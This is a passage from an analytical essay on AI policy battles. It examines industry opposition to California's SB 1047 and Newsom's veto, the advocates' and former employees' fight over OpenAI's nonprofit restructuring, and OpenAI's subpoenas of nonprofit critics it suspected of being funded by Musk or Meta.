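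Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who was reportedly founding a start-up, made a related objection. According to Kohler, she warned that outside developers would not build on a model that its maker might have to shut down. Wiener pointed to amendments that limited the key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", and to the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who supported the bill, replied that open models risk irreversible harm, which terms of service banning illegal activity would not prevent.

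If the bill had discouraged open models, Meta would have lost and the sellers of closed models would have gained. This version of the moat theory therefore predicts Meta's opposition, which should not count as evidence against the theory. OpenAI's opposition does, because OpenAI sold closed models and would have gained. Google is a similar case, since its best models were also closed.

Another clause might have helped the incumbents. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how its safety protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, so in practice the labs already at the frontier would have set the standard. But a new company would have had to meet that standard only once it could spend $100 million on a single model, when it would no longer be a small business.

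Transformer also points out that both investors owned stakes in OpenAI. Protecting OpenAI from competition would have raised the value of that holding and lowered the value of many of their others. Their campaign against the bill suggests they expected to lose more money from it than they would gain.

### Liability or licensing?

Lovely contrasted licensing, which can protect established companies, with liability, and the text of SB 1047 supports that contrast. The bill created no licence that only large labs could obtain, and it gave the attorney general new grounds to sue them.

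But the bill added less new liability than this suggests. California's Civil Code, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited in its analysis, already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, so victims of an AI catastrophe could have tried to sue a developer without SB 1047. The bill would have made such a case much easier to prove. A developer would have had to state its precautions in writing, an auditor would have recorded each failure to follow them, and employees could have reported violations without fear of punishment. The attorney general could also have acted before anyone was hurt if the threat was imminent. A large lab with a lot to lose would have had reason to dislike these provisions, even with the penalties limited to a fraction of its training costs.

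OpenAI did not publicly give liability as its reason for opposing the bill, and few companies would, so this explanation is an inference about motive. The August amendments offer a rough test of it because they narrowed the labs' exposure. If liability was the main obstacle, opposition should have softened. Anthropic's did, but OpenAI, Google and Meta continued to oppose the bill. They may have thought the remaining liability was still too great, or they may have opposed any binding state rule. Their response to SB 1047 doesn't show which, but their response to a law that relied on disclosure and created little liability, as SB 53 did a year later, could.

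The other half of Lovely's explanation is that labs might welcome licensing. The debate over SB 1047 did not test this, but a critic who thinks the labs want a federal licensing agency would need to explain why OpenAI did not ask for one in its letter.

### What changed under industry pressure

The best evidence on the other side is that the industry got much of what it wanted from the legislature even before the veto. Plural Policy's digest describes the bill as it stood in early July, and Kohler describes later changes. Set against the final text, they show how far it moved:

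| Subject | Earlier versions | Bill sent to Newsom |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division that would review developers' certifications and could charge fees | No new division; the attorney general enforces, and an existing agency updates the thresholds with a nine-member board |
| Proof of compliance | Certification under penalty of perjury | A signed statement, without the perjury penalty |
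| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" that the model is safe | "Reasonable care" to avoid critical harm |
| Penalties before any harm | Available more widely | Only for an imminent threat to public safety |
| Independent audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Most of these changes eased the requirements on every company the bill covered, although the earlier audit date tightened them. The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning protected smaller firms, and none of the changes in the table placed a new burden on start-ups. A lab that fought the bill only to improve its terms, as the tobacco companies fought the Senate's version of their settlement, should have won something that held back its rivals. The labs instead got a bill that was weaker for everyone, so if this was regulatory capture, it worked through lax rules rather than barriers to entry.

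The removal of the Frontier Model Division is particularly hard to reconcile with the licensing theory. The division was the closest thing in the bill to the specialised agency Altman had described, although it could not have refused permission to release a model. A lab that hoped to capture such an agency might have wanted to keep it and expand its powers. OpenAI could answer that it had always wanted a federal body, so a Californian one was of no use to it.

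Kohler reports that some advocates complained these concessions had left a watered-down compromise. The sponsors still supported the bill, and Bengio called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation". Only Anthropic changed its position once it had the concessions. A defender of the alliance claim could suspect a staged fight here too, but the other three labs would then have failed to keep their side of the deal.

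### The votes and the veto

The bill met little resistance in the legislature at first. It passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to Plural Policy, which also lists votes from five committees by early July, with a total of one vote against the bill. Opposition had grown by late August. FastDemocracy's page on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists 48 votes in favour in the Assembly on 28 August.

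Published counts of that vote differ, probably because some members voted late. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) shows that seven members added an aye after the roll call and seven others added a no. FastDemocracy's count of 48 ayes includes all seven late ones, which implies 41 at the roll call. A bill needs at least 41 to pass the 80-seat chamber. Six of the seven members who added a no were Democrats, like Wiener. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments on 29 August and sent the bill to Newsom.

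Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and other Democrats in California's congressional delegation had already urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 if it passed, and OpenAI cited their letter in its own. Lofgren argued that the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support the bill's requirements, and that the bill neglected harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes. People could oppose the bill for reasons like hers without any commercial interest in its defeat.

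Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), he was concerned about which models the bill covered. In his veto message, he argued that a law confined to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

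Newsom's veto was the result that OpenAI, Google and Meta had worked for, but he did not give OpenAI's reason for it. Kwon had asked for federal regulation in place of state regulation, while Newsom objected that the bill singled out the wrong models. A new bill that met his objection would have had to regulate some smaller models as well. Such a law would have been far harder on start-ups than SB 1047, and critics could more easily have charged that it protected the largest labs.

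## Why did safety advocates and former staff fight OpenAI's restructuring?

Ten days after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's plan to free its business from a charity's control. Encode, other safety advocates and former employees spent the next year fighting the plan because they believed the charity's control legally obliged OpenAI to put safety ahead of profit.

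### A charity in charge of a company

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. They feared that Google would otherwise be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's articles of incorporation give its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and rule out private gain.

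According to OpenAI (2024), donors gave it about $137 million in cash, but by 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take around $10 billion. It therefore created a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors. Not for Private Gain (2025), the campaign that later opposed the restructuring, describes the subsidiary's safeguards. Investors and employees could earn a return only up to a cap, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

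Altman praised this structure in his May 2023 Senate testimony, at the hearing where he asked for licensing. He told senators that it kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission and that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Six months later, the nonprofit's board fired him. He returned within days, and investors reportedly became wary of the board's power to remove him.

### The plan of December 2024

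On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The new company would run OpenAI's business. The nonprofit would give up control in return for shares, which would pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

OpenAI wanted to restructure mainly to raise money. It wrote that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors on this scale wanted ordinary shares. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags". He worried that a rich nonprofit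 busy with its own projects would leave the company free to become a normal business.

The opponents' deepest objection was about who could take OpenAI to court. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it holds charitable assets, could act against the nonprofit's directors if they neglected the mission. In a public benefit corporation, only shareholders can sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they usually want more profit. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who had covered SB 1047, reported in Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* that legal scholars could not find a case in which a court had held a Delaware benefit corporation liable for failing to pursue its mission.

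### Two briefs in Musk's lawsuit

Musk was already trying to stop the conversion. He had left OpenAI in 2018 after losing a struggle to lead it, and in 2023 he founded xAI to compete with it. Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns* reported that he first sued in a California state court in February 2024. He sued again in August and later asked a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, for an injunction to block the conversion. OpenAI called the request an "evidence-free effort to harass a competitor".

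In late December 2024, Encode (2024) filed a brief supporting the injunction as a "friend of the court", an outsider who offers a judge arguments. It argued that the restructuring would replace OpenAI's duty to humanity with a duty to balance humanity's interests against those of investors. It also argued that the change would undermine a promise in OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, publicly backed Encode's position.

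Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief but refused the injunction in March 2025. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called whether a charitable trust existed "a toss-up". She still offered Musk an early trial on that claim because of the public interest at stake.

On 11 April twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked to file their own brief. Most had worked on safety, alignment or policy, and the group included Saunders and Kokotajlo, who had criticised the company's letter on SB 1047. They argued that giving up the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*, 2025).

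Todor Markov, one of the twelve, added a personal declaration. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about agreements that barred departing employees from ever criticising the company. Markov had come to see the Charter as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic recruits. He also told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares, so he could lose a lot of money if Musk won.

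The brief had little effect on the case. Gonzalez Rogers declined to accept it because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions then before her. The brief is more useful as evidence of what its authors believed and were willing to risk.

### The "Not for Private Gain" letter

On 23 April a second group made the argument in an open letter to the officials who could block the plan, Jennings and California attorney general Rob Bonta.

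The letter has 37 signatories, two of them organisations. Ten of the 35 individuals had worked at OpenAI. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine, leaving out Page Hedley, who worked there in 2017 and 2018. Five of the ten had also joined the court brief, so 17 former employees signed the letter, joined the brief, or did both. Two of Encode's staff signed the letter, as did Hinton, Russell, the Nobel-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and several professors of corporate law. A Catholic social justice lobby and a children's advocacy institute were also represented. Many of these people had no previous connection with the AI safety movement, so the opposition was more than a quarrel among former colleagues.

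The signatories argued that building AGI was only one means to the purpose stated in OpenAI's articles, so helping OpenAI win the race was not enough to justify the change. They also relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case about a charitable foundation. The court held that people who run a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose, and that they exceed the charity's legal powers if they take a step that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to it. The signatories argued that surrendering control of a leading AI company was such a step.

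They argued that a fair price would not fix this, because no sum could buy the nonprofit as much influence over AGI as it already had. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. A separate coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had written to Bonta two weeks earlier, mainly concerned with whether the nonprofit would receive full value for its assets.

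The argument's weak point is its assumption that nonprofit control worked. The signatories themselves alleged that OpenAI, under that control, had rushed safety tests to meet a release date, broken a promise to give a fifth of its computing power to a safety team, and privately lobbied against AI regulation while claiming to support it. These allegations could suggest that the charity's control was already useless. The signatories anticipated this objection and answered that when a company breaks an enforceable commitment, the remedy is to enforce it.

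OpenAI's best reply was that a charity controlling a lab that had run out of money could do little for humanity. The signatories pointed out that investors had complained about the profit caps and the complicated share structure. OpenAI had not explained why fixing those problems required ending the nonprofit's control.

### OpenAI's answers and its revised plan

OpenAI at first defended the plan. It told Goldman that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that Anthropic and xAI were public benefit corporations too. It added that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. Markov did work at Anthropic, but the letter's organisers replied that none of the former OpenAI staff who had signed the letter worked there.

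The comparison with Anthropic had some merit, since the critics were not asking Anthropic or xAI to put a charity in charge. They objected that OpenAI had promised a higher standard and benefited from the promise, not that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly.

On 5 May the company changed course. OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation, but that ordinary shares would replace the capped profits. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". The new plan changed the share structure without formally ending nonprofit control, and the letter had separated the two issues in much the same way.

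It is unclear how much of this the advocates achieved. OpenAI credited unnamed "civic leaders" and talks with the two attorneys general. Jennings's office later credited its own and Bonta's "engagement and prompting." The attorneys general had the legal power to block the deal, and Jennings had opened her review more than two months before Encode filed its brief. The campaign probably strengthened the officials' position and gave them arguments, but they might have demanded nonprofit control without it.

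The change was also smaller than it first appeared. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, had put in $30 billion and could take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed. Its finance chief told investors that "nothing has really changed". In a second letter that May, Not for Private Gain argued that five of the six safeguards it had listed were still at risk and that the sixth, the profit caps, would be removed. Tyler Whitmer, one of its organisers, later objected that hiring and firing the company's directors was "a far cry" from running the business directly.

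OpenAI's lawyers set out the company's case in a 13-page letter to Bonta on 15 May, which Obsolete obtained. They were answering the California coalition, not Whitmer's group. They confirmed that the nonprofit would be able to fire the new company's directors, and wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of OpenAI's unusual governance. Lovely thought the claim about investors contradicted a report that an earlier funding round had attracted more money than OpenAI needed. Both could be true, since some investors may have stayed away while others competed to invest.

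Much of the letter concerned Musk, whose name appeared nearly twenty times. The lawyers wrote that OpenAI's "most powerful detractors" had sponsored a false story about it, and that many of them would profit if it faltered. Meanwhile, OpenAI was emailing members of the same coalition to propose a partnership built on "trust, transparency, and shared goals". Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, complained that the company was now implying its members worked with Musk.

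### The attorneys general's terms

In late October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed, with conditions, not to object to the restructuring. The California Attorney General (2025) signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October, and OpenAI completed the restructuring the next day. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists conditions much like California's.

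Only the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint the directors of the public benefit corporation, and it can also remove them. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one other nonprofit director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.

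Under other terms, the company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. OpenAI must also give him 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or to any change in the company's mission, and pay for the experts he hires to review such changes.

In November the campaigners published their verdict, Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). They called the result "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan. Their comparison shows what became of the six safeguards in the April letter:

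| Safeguard | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only for safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general can enforce the mission | Yes | No | Only through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
| Profits above a cap go to the nonprofit | Yes | No | No; the nonprofit holds 26 per cent of the company and may receive more shares |
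| Most directors must be independent | Yes | No requirement | Yes |
| The nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI will stop competing with and assist a safer project near AGI | Yes | No by default | The company adopts the Charter, but its certificate of incorporation omits the promise |

The opponents therefore lost two of the six outright. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 now includes AGI models. Microsoft's earlier contract had excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could keep AGI off the market if that seemed best for humanity.

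The nonprofit did better financially than the first plan suggested. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued its shares at about $130 billion, compared with roughly $30 billion in January news reports. Part of the increase came from OpenAI's rising value, but the nonprofit's stake also grew, from between 9 and 19 per cent to 26 per cent. It will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaigners disliked this bonus because it could encourage the nonprofit to favour speed over caution.

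The effect of the safety powers depends on who uses them. When the deal closed, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The board's decision to fire Altman in 2023 may be a counterexample, but he was reinstated, and three of the four directors who fired him left the board.

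The campaigners regretted that the rule requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission does not clearly cover lobbying. The directors may therefore weigh shareholders' profits when they decide whether to fight a state AI safety bill.

### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk's case reached trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, months after OpenAI completed the restructuring. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying a charity and enriching themselves, and he wanted damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman removed from the board. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk was suing because he could not control it.

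AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that, after a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They did not decide whether his claims had merit. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims. An appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, and Musk would have to overturn the finding on timing before any court considered the rest of his case.

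The dismissal therefore doesn't show that the former employees and Not for Private Gain were wrong about charity law. The attorneys general didn't settle that question either, because they negotiated terms instead of suing.

### Opponents of OpenAI, but whose allies?

The dispute is good evidence against a working partnership between safety advocates and OpenAI. OpenAI had already attacked the advocates' main project, SB 1047. The advocates then tried to stop OpenAI's restructuring, on which billions of dollars of investment depended, first in court and then through the officials who could forbid it. An ally might criticise OpenAI's safety testing to look independent, but it would be unlikely to put the company's funding at risk.

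The former employees also appear to have been sincere. Markov's shares gave him a reason to stay quiet, but he worked for a rival that might gain if OpenAI stumbled, so his overall interest is less clear than his statement suggests. His job doesn't explain why the other eleven opposed the restructuring. The group's past jobs support one part of Andreessen's argument, because OpenAI and the safety movement had shared staff. But those ties did not prevent conflict, and some of the people who had worked for both became the company's best-informed opponents. If the two sides were partners in OpenAI's early years, they no longer were by 2025.

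The dispute doesn't rule out parallel support, because no industry-wide rule was at stake. OpenAI could have resisted nonprofit control while still hoping for a federal licensing agency that kept out newcomers. But the October terms don't suggest that kind of capture, because they bind only OpenAI, already one of the largest labs, and put no burden on start-ups.

The harder problem is that OpenAI's competitors wanted the advocates to succeed. Musk was suing OpenAI while he ran xAI. In December 2024 Meta, which had just helped defeat Encode's bill, urged Bonta to stop the conversion, warning of "seismic implications" for the industry, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. xAI and Meta would both have gained if OpenAI had found it harder to raise money. Encode supplied a public-interest argument for an injunction that Musk wanted, much as Yandle's Baptists did for the bootleggers. But the injunction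 would have restrained only OpenAI, which would not have benefited from it.

OpenAI itself wrote the promise to assist a safer project in 2018, before Anthropic existed, and the two rivals that openly tried to stop the restructuring were Musk and Meta. These facts count against the idea that the advocates were defending Anthropic's interests. A believer in the single-firm version could similarly suspect this because a competitor with a reputation for caution would benefit if OpenAI ever kept the promise.

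Critics of the restructuring could want the same result as an OpenAI competitor without working for one. Not for Private Gain told Obsolete that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from competitors, including Musk. OpenAI did not take such denials on trust and later subpoenaed several of its critics.

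## Were OpenAI's critics working for its competitors?

During the fight over its restructuring, OpenAI suspected that Musk or Meta was secretly funding or directing the groups that opposed it, which would mean those groups were working with a rival lab. In 2025 it used Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from at least seven nonprofits.

### Why OpenAI was suspicious

OpenAI had good reason to be wary of Musk. In early 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid to take it over. Fortune (2025) reported from a court filing that he had asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to help finance the bid. Zuckerberg did not join it, according to Reuters. Meta had also urged California's attorney general to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Musk and Meta might both have wanted a charity to argue their case.

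The evidence against particular groups was much weaker. An early target was the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), which supported AB 501, a California bill that could have blocked OpenAI's restructuring before legislators amended the bill. Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025) described a letter in which OpenAI's lawyer suggested that the coalition was echoing arguments Musk had made in court. The coalition denied any link to him. The resemblance proves little, because the law professors and former employees who wrote to the attorneys general that April had also argued that OpenAI was betraying its charitable purpose.

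OpenAI tried to subpoena CANI and then filed a complaint against it with California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying rules, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). The news site ChainCatcher reported that OpenAI alleged CANI might have invented its leaders' identities and had not reported its lobbying costs.

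One of OpenAI's clues was that CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that the owners, an elderly couple, explained that their street used to be called Tesla Street. OpenAI had called the chair a "prop" who hid an opponent's real identity, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*. An OpenAI representative also suggested, on a call with nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, that competitors were funding them.

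### Who received subpoenas

In a US federal lawsuit, lawyers for either side can subpoena an outsider without first asking a judge. A subpoena for documents obliges the recipient to search its records and hand over those the subpoena covers. If the recipient objects in writing, the side that issued the subpoena must ask a court to enforce it. The recipient can also ask a court to quash (cancel) the subpoena. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware noted in one opinion that courts generally give outsiders "special protection" against undue burden, but that anyone who wants a subpoena quashed must prove that it should be. A small group may therefore need a lawyer even if the demand is unreasonable.

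Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, counted at least seven nonprofits that had disclosed subpoenas by 20 October 2025. They had different work, different funders and different connections to Musk:

| Recipient | Work | When OpenAI served it | What is known about links to Musk or Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Campaigns for AI safety laws | Early August 2025 | Says Musk has never funded it or spoken to it |
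| The Midas Project | Monitors AI companies | 19 August 2025 | Says it has never taken Musk's money or spoken to him |
| Future of Life Institute | Campaigns against large-scale risks from AI | August 2025 (its president) and 2 October 2025 (the institute) | Musk gave it $10 million for research grants in 2015 |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Legal advocacy | By October 2025 | Has publicly criticised Musk |
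| Ekō | Consumer campaigns against large companies | By October 2025 | Says small donors supply over 70 per cent of its money; has campaigned against Musk |
| San Francisco Foundation | Charitable foundation | By October 2025 | Told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk |
| CANI | Campaigned for AB 501 | 2025, before OpenAI's complaint | Denies any link to Musk |

Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, also each received a personal subpoena. Calvin and Encode received their subpoenas in early August, according to *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025).

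### What OpenAI demanded

*OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces in full the nine requests OpenAI made to Encode. Several fit OpenAI's stated purpose. OpenAI asked about any part Musk had played in founding Encode, any gifts from him, and any involvement in his bid for OpenAI. It also asked about coordination with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute.

Other requests went well beyond OpenAI's rivals. The company asked for the name of every Encode donor, with the amount and date of each gift, and for all of Encode's documents about OpenAI's governance. It also asked for all documents and communications about SB 53, the California transparency bill then before the legislature, which Encode had helped draft, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. That request mentioned Musk's possible involvement only as one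 example of what it covered.

The demands on the other groups were similarly broad. OpenAI asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed almost a year earlier, and about AB 501. It asked The Midas Project for a full list of funders and everything related to OpenAI's structure. The group had organised an open letter about the restructuring with more than 10,000 signatures. It had also compiled The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on the company, partly from confidential conversations with former employees, so full compliance would have shown OpenAI which former employees had talked to its critics.

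### Intimidation or a search for hidden funding?

Calvin went public about the subpoena in October 2025, after Newsom signed SB 53. He said a sheriff's deputy had brought it to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to "intimidate their critics and imply that Elon is behind all of them". He conceded that OpenAI might have been acting in good faith if it had asked Encode only about its funders and any contact with Musk, but he objected to its demand for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees while the bill was still under debate.

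Johnston had a similar complaint. He said he would have been happy to tell OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, and its lawyers could have checked his group's tax filing, which showed income of less than $75,000 the year before. He suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm its critics with paperwork just before the attorneys general ruled on the restructuring.

OpenAI's Jason Kwon called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation". He argued that Encode had chosen to support Musk in court without fully disclosing its funding, and that it was strange for a safety group to take Musk's side. On the request about SB 53, he said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He added that the deputy was probably working part-time for a firm that delivers legal papers, and that the deputy had called Calvin beforehand. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's lawyer, said the company wanted to know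 whether the groups' backers owned stakes worth billions of dollars in its competitors.

O'Leary's question is reasonable, since a donor who owns part of a rival could profit from a campaign against OpenAI even if the rival knew nothing about the gift. A public-interest group that asks officials to block a company's plans should expect questions about its money, but that doesn't give the company a legal right to the answers.

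Michael Page, a former litigator and former OpenAI employee, made the most detailed case against Kwon. Page had worked on the Not for Private Gain letter, so he was not neutral. He accepted that OpenAI had a right to some information about Musk because it had filed counterclaims accusing him of harassment, but he argued that its requests had to be narrow and have some factual basis. Encode was a friend of the court, not a party to the case, and Page said its brief already disclosed who had paid for the brief. Kwon's complaint could still be accurate, because a group can say who paid for a brief without naming all its donors.

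Kwon's explanation is weaker for the other recipients. Page pointed out that The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed no brief in Musk's case. All three had campaigned against the restructuring and criticised Musk in public. Kwon replied that several groups, including some "suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns that supported Musk's position. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that Johnston answered that his group was 19 months old and had said Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". By that count, the group began around March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit but nine months before OpenAI published its restructuring plan. The closeness to the lawsuit gives Kwon's suspicion a little support, but many people became interested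 in OpenAI's conduct at about that time.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant to the lawsuit. He added that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal costs. In OpenAI's favour, it asked Calvin only for documents, when it could also have made him testify under oath for a day. The journalist Timothy Lee thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That is less likely because Kwon defended the requests after seeing the reaction to them.

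OpenAI may have sincerely believed that its critics worked for Musk, or it may have been trying to frighten them. Either way, it was not working with its critics, so it matters little to the alliance question which account is right.

### Criticism from inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly wrote of Calvin's account that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. Achiam agreed with OpenAI that Musk was "out to get us" but thought the company had plenty of public material to use against Musk. He warned that OpenAI could lose people's trust if it even seemed to target "the little guy", and compared the episode to its earlier attempt to stop departing staff from criticising it.

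Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about such tactics. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman in 2023, praised some of OpenAI's safety work but condemned "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. Achiam, Adler and Toner are only three people, and only Achiam still worked there, but their reactions suggest that the decision to pursue the nonprofits came from OpenAI's legal and policy leadership and did not reflect a view everyone at the company shared.

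### What the inquiry produced

The nonprofits did not give OpenAI most of what it wanted. Calvin said that he and Encode objected to handing over private communications and that OpenAI never replied. Kwon described civil exchanges between the two sides' lawyers, in which Calvin's lawyer said some documents did not exist and refused other requests. Discovery, when the parties collect evidence, had closed by then, and Kwon said most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. Johnston told Field that he had so far avoided producing everything OpenAI had asked for. It is less clear how the other five groups responded.

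The court had also become sceptical. In August 2025 a judge who had let OpenAI investigate Musk's takeover bid said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was attempting. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further discovery about the bid and any role Meta had played in it, ruling that it would have to wait. The magistrate judge did not decide whether any particular nonprofit had to answer its subpoena.

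The delay matched the schedule for the whole case. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had postponed OpenAI's harassment claims against Musk until after the trial of Musk's claims, according to *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk*, an article from the same month. That trial, which Musk lost in May 2026, therefore did not test the theory that he was behind the nonprofits.

OpenAI continued to look for proof of a campaign against it. In April 2026, Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The news site ArcaMax reported that his letter cited a New Yorker report that Musk had hired investigators to collect damaging material on Altman. If the New Yorker report is right, Musk was willing to pay for covert attacks on OpenAI,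 which makes the original suspicion more reasonable. But the report is not evidence that he paid Encode or The Midas Project.

By late 2026 OpenAI had not publicly shown that a competitor had funded any of the seven groups' campaigns against it. OpenAI still has a page, *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI*, where it accuses Musk of running a smear campaign and coordinating with Zuckerberg. It does not say there that either man funded any nonprofit critic.

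How much this absence of evidence counts depends on the group:

- **Encode** has the strongest denial, because a lawyer who falsely tells the other side that documents do not exist risks punishment by the court.
- **The Midas Project** had so little income that large secret payments from Musk are hard to imagine, unless they went somewhere other than its accounts.
- **The Future of Life Institute** did take Musk's money, but ten years earlier. OpenAI had also taken his money in its early years, so an old gift is poor evidence that he controlled the recipient in 2025.
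- **CANI** is the hardest to judge. OpenAI's allegations about its leaders and lobbying are unproven, but they concern whether the group was what it claimed to be, and a denial does little to answer that.

### What the subpoenas cost the groups

Encode had three employees. It found lawyers who would work for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston, his group's only employee, tried to buy legal insurance after the subpoenas. Every insurer he approached refused, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He said this had made the group "uninsurable" and called it another way of constraining speech. In 2026 The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed the subpoenas among the reasons that nonprofit and foundation leaders remained uneasy about OpenAI.

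These harms make a staged conflict between OpenAI and the groups very unlikely, so the subpoenas are strong evidence against a working partnership between them. A lab that wanted a partner to look independent could criticise it in public at no risk. It would have no reason to leave that partner without insurance or to subpoena the names of its donors and confidential sources. The Center for AI Safety, whose founder advised xAI, was not among the seven recipients.

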